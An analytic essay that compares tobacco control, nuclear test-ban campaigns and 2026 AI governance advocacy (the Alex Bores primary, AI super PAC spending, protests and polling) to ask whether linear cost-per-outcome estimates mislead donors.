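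Britain's first bill failed to pass before the 2024 election, but the next government revived the idea. The law received royal assent in April 2026 (Partridge 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, since updated). The charity Action on Smoking and Health calls this "the beginning of the end for smoking" in *New year, new smokefree future*.

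Even if the British ban lasts, it will work slowly. The oldest people it covers turn 18 on the day it starts, so at first almost nobody loses the right to buy cigarettes. Ten years later it will cover adults up to the age of 27, but most smoking deaths occur decades later in life. Future parliaments will have many chances to repeal it before most of the benefits arrive.

Bans on selling cigarettes have failed before. Washington passed the first statewide ban in 1893, and 15 other states followed with similar anti-smoking laws over the next 30 years. Legislatures later repealed these laws, and smoking became far more common.

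### What a linear estimate would have predicted

In 1990, about 25.5% of American adults smoked, down from 42.4% in 1965. A donor who expected the rate to keep falling by the same number of points each year would have predicted about 2% by 2025, while one who expected it to keep falling by the same proportion would have predicted about 12%. The actual rate was 9%, so the first forecast was too optimistic. Neither forecast required foreseeing the 1998 settlement or the burst of smoke-free laws.

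That forecast assumes continued campaigning, so it doesn't show what each dollar achieved, but it does show that decades of sudden legal victories can add up to a fairly smooth fall in smoking. The custom that tipped also accounted for only a small part of the harm. In 2014 the Surgeon General attributed about 480,000 American deaths a year to smoking, about 41,000 of them to secondhand smoke. Smoke-free workplaces also helped some smokers quit, but this benefit came gradually.

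A linear estimate would have been badly wrong about the campaign to pass Proposition 99. The tobacco industry spent about $21 million against it, roughly ten times what supporters spent, and lost by 58% to 42%. Supporters secured more than $100 million a year for tobacco control with about $2 million of campaigning, although two earlier ballot defeats might have persuaded a donor to stay away. A donor considering that campaign needed to estimate the chance of winning and how long the programme would last. Past progress per dollar was a reasonable guide to what further spending would achieve across tobacco control as a whole, which included hundreds of local laws, tax rises and advertising campaigns.

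## Nuclear test bans: the treaty of 1963 and the stalled treaty of 1996

Opponents of nuclear testing had to change the policy of three governments, one of which held no free elections, whereas tobacco campaigners could win one town at a time. In 1963 they got a treaty that ended most tests in the open air, but testing continued underground for decades. A 1996 treaty against all tests still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect, but almost every country obeys it.

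### From Castle Bravo to the Moscow treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. It was almost twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them later died. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, though its own studies had raised doubts about strontium-90, which gets into milk and then into children's bones. The American, Soviet and British governments carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

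The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) introduced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement that called on all countries to stop testing nuclear weapons. Within a year it had about 130 local chapters. From late 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth, eventually about 300,000 of them, and found that strontium-90 levels in the teeth had risen with testing.

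The Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958 and challenged the United States and Britain to follow. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had warned President Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" from further tests would be "outweighed by the political losses", according to IPPNW's *from the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023). After a last round of tests on all sides, a moratorium began in November and lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Two months later, about 50,000 women marched in 60 American cities in the first action by a new group, Women Strike for Peace. The superpowers still tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

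Talks on a permanent ban had stalled over underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. American negotiators at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later 8 to 10, and President Kennedy would have considered five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. The gap arose partly because American Air Force analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, and therefore how many inspections a ban would need. Secrecy hid the error for years. Better seismology might have done more to bring about a full ban than further protest marches.

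The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a reason to try again. In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for a fresh start and announced new talks in Moscow. In July, Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Such a ban needed no inspectors, because each side could detect these tests with its own equipment. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

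### Letters, polls and 80 votes

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. By one account, letters to Congress early in August ran about 15 to 1 against it. But *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) had found a large majority in favour in July. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey in which only about 13% of people opposed the treaty, while 22% of men and 47% of women had no opinion or hadn't heard of it. These surveys make it very hard to believe the claim, repeated by Common Dreams (2013), that 80% of the public were opposed. The early letters probably came from a small and determined minority, like the opponents of background checks for gun buyers.

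Kennedy appealed to the public on television and set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, run largely by Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE. Public support seems to have changed little. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, puts it between 70% and 79% at the time of ratification, about the same as Harris had found before the campaign. If the committee had any effect, it was probably that senators heard more from people who already agreed with it.

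The military mattered more, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. Kennedy therefore promised them four "safeguards". One was a programme of "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, and another was to keep the country ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. The Press (1963) reported that the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, came out in favour while Kennedy was preparing a letter to reassure doubtful senators. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the 66 votes needed.

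### Whether the movement forced the issue

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the disarmament movement most of the credit. In *The Power of Protest*, he compares a history of nuclear restraint that omits it to a history of civil rights laws that omits the civil rights movement. Government documents partly support him. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He and Dulles wanted a halt to testing mainly to improve the country's image abroad.

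Wittner's *Looking Back* also describes how Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in December 1962 and again the following April, when Khrushchev felt that the Americans had tricked him over inspections. After six hours of talk, Khrushchev accepted that it had been an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then suggested the June speech and wrote a draft of it. These trips cost very little and may have been the most valuable thing anyone in the movement did, but they depended on one man whom the Pope and the president both trusted, so a donor could not have paid for ten more like them.

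Graham doubts that fear of fallout moved the American public much. Unlike other historians, he separates support for American testing from support for an agreement to stop tests on both sides. In surveys between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60% said the United States should go on testing and 28% said it should not. Weeks after the *Lucky Dragon* came home, 71% wanted the hydrogen bomb tests to continue. A majority opposed American atmospheric tests in only one survey, during the moratorium. But most people favoured an agreement that would stop both sides from testing.

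Graham thinks that campaigners hid public support for a mutual ban by pressing for a moratorium, which was much less popular, and that Kennedy learned how popular a mutual ban was only after he had settled for a limited one. This is slightly unfair to SANE, whose first advertisement had asked every country to stop testing. American opinion also could not have determined how many inspectors Khrushchev would let in.

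The timing is the strongest evidence against giving the movement most of the credit. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. American marches can't explain much of his change of position. The journalist I. F. Stone, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1970, doubted that public opinion alone would have produced the treaty. He pointed to the shock of the missile crisis, the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China. Kennedy had his own reasons, mainly the hope of stopping China and others from getting the bomb.

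The two accounts are compatible. The movement helped make American presidents want to offer a test ban, and events outside its control determined when the Soviet Union would accept one.

### How a partial win can drain a movement

The 1963 treaty was a success for public health because the three countries that had done nearly all the testing stopped adding to the fallout. A later government study tentatively attributed more than 11,000 American cancer deaths to fallout from the tests of the 1950s. France and China never signed the treaty and together conducted about 70 more atmospheric tests.

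The treaty did almost nothing to slow the arms race. By the official count, the United States conducted an average of 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. It conducted about two-thirds of its 1,030 tests after the treaty. Underground testing was good enough to develop missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target.

Stone argued that winning the 1963 treaty made the next victory harder. Strontium-90 in a baby's milk had frightened people in a way that nuclear war did not, because they could imagine a child with cancer but not the end of the world. Once the fallout stopped, he wrote, support "evaporated rapidly". The movement did shrink after 1963, but the Vietnam War was also drawing activists away, and relations with Moscow had improved. Graham's polls further complicate Stone's explanation, because if fallout was never the main reason the public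 wanted a ban, the movement would have lost activists more than general support when the fallout stopped.

Suppose a campaign has 100 units of pressure, 60 of which come from fear of fallout. It needs 80 units for a limited ban and 110 for a full one, so it is 10 short of a full ban. If it accepts the limited ban, the fear disappears and the campaign has 40 units left, which is 70 short of a full ban.

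Accepting the limited ban was probably still the right choice. If a full ban is worth 100 and a limited one 30, and a campaign that accepts the limited ban has a 10% chance of winning the rest later, then accepting is worth 30 + 0.1 × 70, or 37. Holding out for a full ban is better only if its chance of success is above 37%. In 1963 the two sides' stated positions were only a few inspections apart, but they also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to go on testing indefinitely. The odds of a full ban were probably lower than 37%, and every year of waiting would have meant more fallout.

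### The 1996 treaty and its 44 ratifications

Campaigners kept asking for a full ban, which was also one of the demands of the nuclear freeze movement in the 1980s. The end of the Cold War made a ban possible. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Congress forced a halt to American tests in 1992, and France and China held their last tests in 1996. That September the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) by 158 votes to 3, after India had blocked it in the smaller body that negotiated it.

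The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Any one of them can block it, whereas blocking the ozone treaty took a large group because that treaty needed countries with two-thirds of the market. If each of the 44 had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would is only about 10%. So far, 35 have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States.

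A two-thirds rule would have put the 1996 treaty into force long ago. But treaties bind only their members, and the countries still outside include most of those likely to test. The negotiators chose the 44 countries that must ratify it so that rivals would all be bound together, which also let each rival block the treaty from taking effect.

The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in October 1999, when it received 48 of the 67 votes it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it, whereas the Council for a Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009) notes that most Republican senators had supported the 1963 treaty. The public still supported test bans; in a poll that summer, 82% favoured ratifying the treaty.

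This is a problem for a rule that Graham drew from more than 500 surveys and four arms control efforts. He concluded that support of 60% to 69% usually prevails even over powerful officials, and that support above 80% "sweeps all political opposition away". The rule fitted the cases he drew it from but failed on the next test ban. If it were reliable, a campaign could use an opinion poll to measure how far it was from the threshold.

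### A norm without a law

Countries conducted about 2,050 nuclear tests between 1945 and the signing of the CTBT in 1996, or about 40 a year. In the 30 years since, there have been about ten, by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 countries have signed the treaty and none is openly violating it. The treaty has never entered into force, so an evaluation based only on its legal status would count it as a failure despite the drop in testing.

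Self-interest explains some of this restraint. The United States has more data from past tests than anyone else, and experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if it resumed testing, others would follow and catch up. That reasoning applies much less to India and China, which have tested far less than the United States and probably have more to learn from another test. Yet neither has openly held one since the 1990s. They seem to be responding partly to what other countries expect of them and would do in return, which is how a norm works. The treaty may not be the only reason for the restraint, because most of the large powers had stopped testing before they signed it.

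A norm of this kind can also tip the other way, since each country's restraint depends on that of the others. In October 2025 President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, as *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses. The United States has since accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020, which China denies. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, warned in November 2026 that a single test could set off a "domino effect".

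The lack of a treaty in force matters most in a dispute like this one. The monitoring network detected a seismic event on the day of the alleged Chinese test, but the data are inconclusive. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit the site. Without inspections, the accusation remains unresolved and gives other countries a reason to test. Governments are trying to make up for the lack of inspections in other ways. In September 2026, the United States set off a conventional explosion under the Nevada desert to improve its detection of small tests, according to the agency that runs its nuclear weapons programme (NNSA, 2026). American and Chinese officials have also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

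### Estimates made in 1960, 1962 and 1964

A donor who projected recent results forward would have gone wrong at each of these dates, though not always in the same direction.

| Date | Recent results | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | No American, Soviet or British tests for over a year | A permanent full ban soon | Testing resumed in 1961, and 1962 set a record of 178 tests |
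| Late 1962 | The moratorium had collapsed | No ban | A limited treaty within a year |
| 1964 | A treaty after six years of campaigning | A ban on underground tests by about 1970 | A full ban signed in 1996 and still not in force |

In the spring of 1960 the negotiators were close to a deal, so a donor who believed in tipping points would have raised an estimate that was already too high. The deal was lost in May, after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. In 1964 a donor who looked closely at the threshold would have improved on the projection and given less, because the safeguards had committed the government to underground testing just as the movement was losing its most frightening issue.

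Only the estimate from late 1962 was too low. Nobody could have known that Khrushchev was about to change his mind, but donating to the movement would still have been defensible. If the whole movement cost $10 million and raised the chance of the treaty by five percentage points, and if further atmospheric tests without a treaty would have killed as many Americans as those of the 1950s, then the movement prevented 550 deaths on average, at about $18,000 each. A donor who wanted to slow the arms race would have achieved very little with the same $10 million.

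## Estimates made for AI governance campaigns

In October 2025, Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, published an estimate of what donations to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress would do. Unlike someone estimating today what a donation would have achieved in 1962, he didn't know the outcome. Bores, a New York state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes developers of the largest AI models follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. He was running in Manhattan's 12th district, which is so Democratic that the party's primary in June 2026 would decide the seat.

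### The price of one percentage point

Seven inputs go into Neyman's estimate. Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, went through them one by one and rebuilt the model.

| Input | Neyman's value |
|---|---|
| Cost of one more vote | $300 |
| Voters in the primary | 90,000 |
| Winner's margin | Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 points |
| Chance that Bores is one of the top two | 2/3 |
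| Chance that he is the one trailing | 1/2 |
| Value of early money | Twice that of late money |
| Discount for opponents' response | 10% |

With 90,000 voters, one percentage point of the vote is 900 votes, which would cost $270,000. Those votes change the result only if Bores would otherwise finish second by less than a point, and the chance of that is 1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 90. So $270,000 raises his chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points, or $243,000 per point. Counting early money double cuts that to about $122,000, and the discount for opponents raises it to $135,000.

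Neyman's own figure was $105,000, because he estimated the chance of a narrow loss with a more detailed model of how the candidates might split the vote. He estimated $85,000 for money given on the day Bores announced, when a large first-day total would make news, with a 50% range of $40,000 to $170,000. Dickens replaced most of the single numbers with ranges and got a 50% range of $36,000 to $380,000.

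Most of the uncertainty comes from the cost per vote. Neyman had started from $100, a figure he had heard from experts, and tripled it because New York is an expensive place to campaign. In 15 minutes of searching, Dickens found a study of elections from 1990 to 2000 that gave $145, and an experiment with campaign mailings that implied an implausibly low cost. He thought the best way to improve the estimate would be to spend another five to ten hours on this number.

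This is a threshold model because a gift changes who wins only if it moves Bores past the leader. It is also linear, because it treats every margin from 0 to 30 points as equally likely, which gives each extra vote the same 1 in 81,000 chance of deciding the race. In the general formula for thresholds, F rises in a straight line over the range that a donor's money could cover. An estimator can therefore include a threshold and still credit each dollar with the same progress.

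The cost per vote can't stay constant indefinitely as spending grows. At the initial cost per vote, $8.1 million would buy 27,000 votes, enough to close a 30-point gap, but no campaign could win that many votes at that rate.

### What happened to the price

Two months before the vote, Neyman revised his figures in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, up from 20%, in line with prediction markets. But he thought that a $3,500 donation would bring in only about five votes, at $700 each, and raise the chance of winning by little more than 0.01 percentage points. Raising it by a full point therefore cost up to $350,000, more than three times as much as in late 2025.

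The race had stayed close, which made each donation about 1.5 times as valuable. But other people's spending had cut the effect of a dollar by a factor of 2.5, and the bonus for early money had expired. A donation was therefore worth less than before, even though the campaign was nearer the threshold.

Spending by AI-related super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate, then grew. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $9.7 million in early June. By primary day the total was $27 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Committees that favour AI safety had spent $19 million for Bores, and Leading the Future, the industry-backed network, had spent $8 million against him. Nearly two-thirds of the money was spent in the last few weeks, when, by Neyman's estimate, it was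 worth least.

On 23 June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) described the race as the second most expensive House primary on record.

With 90,000 voters, a four-point gap is 3,600 votes. Turnout may have been higher, which would make the gap larger. Those votes would have cost $1.1 million at Neyman's first price of $300 each and $2.5 million at his second. Bores's outside supporters spent $19 million, and he still lost. At $300 each, that would have bought 63,000 votes, about twice as many as he received. Even if the money had won him every vote he got, the average price would have been about $600. The $300 figure can't have held at that scale, though it may have been about right for the first few hundred thousand dollars, which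 is the spending Neyman was estimating for.

Opposing spending explains part of this. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million in support of Lasher, so outsiders spent roughly $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for his main rival. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in lobbying, where wealthy groups attract wealthy opponents. Dickens had already thought a 10% discount for opponents was too low, and that discount covered only Leading the Future. Bloomberg had promised $5 million by April and eventually gave twice that, perhaps in response to the money behind Bores, though nobody outside his circle knows whether that was the reason.

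### How much one defeat shows

Neyman had put the chance of defeat at 80%, so the defeat is only weak evidence against his estimate. If a sceptic had put it at 95%, someone who began by trusting the two equally should now favour the sceptic by only 54 to 46.

The margin is more informative. In October Neyman had guessed that Lasher would get 35% of the vote and Bores 25%, and Bores did ten points better than that. A $100,000 donation did not change the result, but a few million dollars, well spent, might have. That was not true in 2022, when AI safety donors and other effective altruists backed Carrick Flynn in a Democratic primary in Oregon. He lost by about 18 points, although a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had spent more than $10 million supporting him.

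It would take a record of many races to tell whether estimates like Neyman's are too high or too low. Races of this kind are rare, and super PACs choose most of their races for other reasons.

### Whether the attacks helped Bores

People who followed the race disagree about what Leading the Future's $8 million achieved. Some think it worked, because the network's main target lost. Neyman had expected the network to take credit for a defeat whether or not it caused one.

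The other reading is that the attacks made Bores a serious candidate. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before they began (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Piper (2026) also says in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that he gained support after the attacks began. By March, after nearly $2 million of attack advertising, a poll put him at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Neyman thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances by bringing him favourable national coverage.

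The timing fits, but most of this evidence comes from Bores's side. The March poll came from Public First Action, the group whose super PACs were spending to support him. Little-known candidates also tend to gain as voters start paying attention, and Bores had $19 million of advertising in his favor. The attacks probably brought him publicity that a state legislator could not otherwise have had, but no one knows how many votes he gained from it after subtracting those he lost because of the attacks.

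The value of a donation to Bores also depends on who beat him. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, as Axios noted, and after winning he pledged to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. He told the AI companies on both sides that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". So the most a donation could achieve was to put Bores in office instead of Lasher, a much smaller difference than that between Bores and a member with no interest in AI. If Lasher does three-quarters of what Bores would have done, each dollar given to Bores had a quarter of the value it would have had against an indifferent opponent.

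### An example for other legislators

One part of the case for Bores depends on something like a tipping point. By Neyman's account, Leading the Future was less interested in beating Bores, who would probably have lost anyway, than in making an example of him. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had done this in 2024 by attacking Katie Porter's Senate campaign in California. Neyman's contacts in Washington told him the threat was working, because advisers were warning members of Congress against supporting AI safety. Neyman expected some of those members to speak up if Bores won despite the attacks.

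Kuran's idea of preference falsification can be applied on a small scale to legislators. Those who privately favour AI rules stay quiet until someone shows that speaking is safe, and each one who speaks makes it safer for the next. If that were right, an election win could be worth far more than one seat, and a model of a single election would underestimate its value.

The elections that followed show little sign that his defeat made legislators more timid, although this reasoning implies it should have. Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate on the same day Bores lost. Leading the Future became more cautious. Legislators' fear seems to have depended on more than one race, so a Bores victory might also have done less to dispel it than Neyman hoped.

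### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that these two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into the Bores race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

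The safety side had spent most of its money by the end of June, when the three super PACs tied to Public First had about $2 million between them and Leading the Future had $31.5 million (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

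Super PACs like to report their candidates' win rate, which is a very poor measure of what their money does. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks down the 92% success rate that Fairshake reported. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Money spent on a sure winner raises the success rate but can't carry anyone past a threshold. The record in competitive races doesn't show that the money was wasted either, since nobody knows how many of those ten winners would have lost without it.

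### From a seat to a law to lower risk

The Bores model covers only the election result. Dickens points out that donors care about preventing a catastrophe, and that a full estimate, which he deferred, would also have to work out how a member of Congress affects which laws pass and how much those laws reduce the risk.

Neyman roughly estimated how much having Bores in Congress would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster from AI. He thought this risk would be about 5 percentage points lower if the American government made wise decisions rather than unwise ones. He attributed a tenth of the government's influence to Congress, guessed that Bores's presence would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later become a senator or a cabinet secretary. The product, 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 2, is a reduction in risk of 1 in 5,000.

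At $105,000 per percentage point of winning chance, 100 points cost $10.5 million, so each 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk costs about $5 million. One reader compared this with the $100 million that some donors would consider a good bet. But nobody has data on any of the four steps. If the first three guesses are each three times too high, the estimated benefit is 27 times too high, a larger error than the elevenfold width of Dickens's range for the election. The guess that Bores would make Congress 2% better also depends on who would otherwise hold the seat, and that person turned out to be a co-sponsor of his bill.

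It was debatable whether the effect was even positive. One commenter who wants a ban on the most advanced AI worried that Bores, who had called safety the pro-innovation position, might resist such a ban more firmly than the average Democrat.

A tipping point is a minor source of error in these estimates. Adding one would either adjust the best-understood part of the calculation or multiply the least-understood part by another guess.

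### Research or advocacy

Others have argued for AI campaigns without estimating what they would cost. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that drafted and lobbied for AI safety bills, published a series of essays on how donors divide their money. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and thought the ratio was backwards. He argued that the main problem is that companies gain more from releasing risky systems than they lose if something goes wrong. He thought researchers already understood this well enough and that changing it would take political work. He saw nothing to gain from waiting for more research, because it wouldn't teach anyone how to lobby.

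A head-count like this supports the conclusion only with a further assumption about how the two kinds of work combine. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of research times the square root of advocacy, so that both matter equally. With three researchers per advocate, one more advocate then adds three times as much as one more researcher. If research instead has three-quarters of the weight (exponents of 3/4 and 1/4), one more of either adds the same amount. The dispute is therefore about the weights, which nobody has measured. The argument claims that donors have put too little into one of two inputs, and it does not involve a tipping point.

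The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 when it could not raise enough money. It had planned to get bills written, make them familiar to congressional offices and have them ready for a crisis, and its head hadn't expected them to pass quickly. An evaluator who counted laws passed would have scored it at zero, so the closure looks like a clear example of the error that Côté and Steuwer describe.

The head of the group thought instead that the main funders had relied too heavily on one person's loss of interest in the organisation and had no written criteria for comparing grants. Others suspected that hostile articles had scared the funders off. The group's head is an interested party, but if he is even roughly right, the funders weren't using any estimate, so a linear one can't have misled them. A reader of Neyman's post remarked that public calculations as thorough as Neyman's were extremely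 rare. Having so few to check makes it hard to support the claim that such estimates systematically undervalue AI campaigns.

### Political will as the bottleneck

In mid-2026, the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argued that the whole field lacks political will, not ideas. He wrote that companies neglect cheap precautions researchers recommended years ago, and that governments won't require them until the 100 to 1,000 people who matter most understand the danger. He admitted that he had a stake in the answer, since his organisation does this kind of work.

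He supported the argument with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to control AI systems. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if governments and companies carry on roughly as they are. He first put the risk under a strong, enforced international agreement at 7%, then revised his views, which the CeSIA head summarised as 19%. The 19% figure implies that such an agreement would reduce the risk by 26 percentage points. To match Neyman's 1 in 5,000, a campaign would have to raise the chance of an agreement by only 0.08 percentage points. Nobody has estimated what that increase would cost.

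The essay counts members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of human control over it. The count rose from a handful in early 2023 to 39 by mid-2026 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats), and the essay says it doubles about every five and a half months. That rate can describe only part of the period, because if the handful was three, the count doubled roughly every eleven months overall. If growth continued from 39, half of Congress would have spoken by late 2027 at the faster rate, but not until early 2029 at the slower one. Discussing a risk also falls far short of voting for a law, and the essay counts only about three members who had gone much further than talking.

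Growth by doubling may reflect contagion, with each member who speaks making it easier for others, but the same curve would appear if all of them were reacting to the same AI news. The essay mostly argues for patience. It cites research on deep canvassing, in which volunteers' ten-minute doorstep conversations shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that officials need to hear the case many times. It also repeats Kingdon's argument about policy windows, that a crisis will produce laws only if someone has done the preparatory work. Both arguments support funding steady work whose results arrive late, whether or not there is a tipping point.

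The evidence that this kind of advocacy works is mostly anecdotal. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded Canadian members of parliament from several parties to go on record about superintelligence, and hearings followed. That is an impressive result for one employee, but the essay does not account for employees elsewhere who had no success.

### What protests have achieved

The effects of protest are easier to measure than those of private lobbying, because rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. In a 2013 study, Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared American counties where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the first large Tea Party rallies against taxes and government spending, with similar counties where it stayed dry. The dry counties had bigger rallies and cast more Republican votes in 2010. The researchers estimated 7 to 14 extra votes for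 each extra protester. The bigger rallies also strengthened the local movement, so some of the effect sustained itself.

This allows a crude comparison with Neyman's price. If all of PauseAI's $600,000 is charged to its largest protest, which drew 300 people, each protester cost $2,000. If each were worth 7 to 14 votes, a vote would cost between $143 and $286, less than Neyman's $300. The comparison favors PauseAI in one important way, because the Tea Party had a major party and a television network to turn its crowds into votes, while marchers in London who want a pause in AI development have no party to vote for. AI protests have so far been too small to repeat the rainfall study on them.

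More disruptive protest may help moderate groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Özden, surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that month could account for some of the change. None of this evidence suggests that protest suddenly starts to work at a certain size. The Tea Party study in particular gives a rate per protester, which an evaluator could use directly in a linear estimate.

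### Those who expect advocacy to backfire

Wasted research costs only the money spent on it, whereas a failed campaign can leave its cause worse off. The usual example in AI policy is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report safety tests on their most powerful models. AI safety advocates had worked with his administration. In replies to the 2025 essays, one critic argued that this work alone had turned Republicans against a subject on which they had been neutral. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

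The head of the Center for AI Policy agreed that relying on an order from one party had been careless. But he thought Republican opposition was shallow and that advocates could avoid the problem by insisting on co-sponsors from both parties. His counterpart at CeSIA answered that AI policy is already partisan, so advocates can no longer prevent that by staying silent. Both replies are reasonable, but they address only one kind of backlash.

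Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in America between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by about 2%. Violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5% and 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. In a close race, a protest can therefore push the result past the threshold against the protesters' aims.

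The Bores race is a milder warning to campaigners on both sides. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores may have helped him, and voters who resent an AI company's money may resent it whichever side it supports. Rogelberg quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, as doubting that AI is a top priority for voters. In a survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance than any other issue.

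## How close AI policy is to a threshold

How close AI policy is to a threshold depends on whether the threshold is in public opinion, politicians' attention to AI, Congress, or talks between governments. By December 2026, most Americans had wanted more regulation for at least a year, and politicians' attention to AI was rising quickly. But a federal law still needed the signature of a president who opposed slowing AI down, and talks with China had produced only general statements and a promise of more talks.

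### Most Americans already want rules

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and even people who love AI (57%) wanted more regulation. Gallup has also found majorities in favor of government regulation and independent expert testing.

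In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life rose 11 percentage points in a year to 55% (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026).

None of this looks like a tipping point. Support was already above half and grew by a few points. Further growth might not change much, just as 90% public support made little difference to the campaign for gun background checks.

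Support also depends heavily on which rule is proposed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveys opinion on testing and blocking AI systems. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll on standards that would slow development. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, had voters choose between pairs of policies.

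| Policy | In favour | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% | Verasight |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | Quinnipiac |
| Federal power to block a risky system | 80% | Verasight |
| More regulation in general | 66% | Navigator Research |
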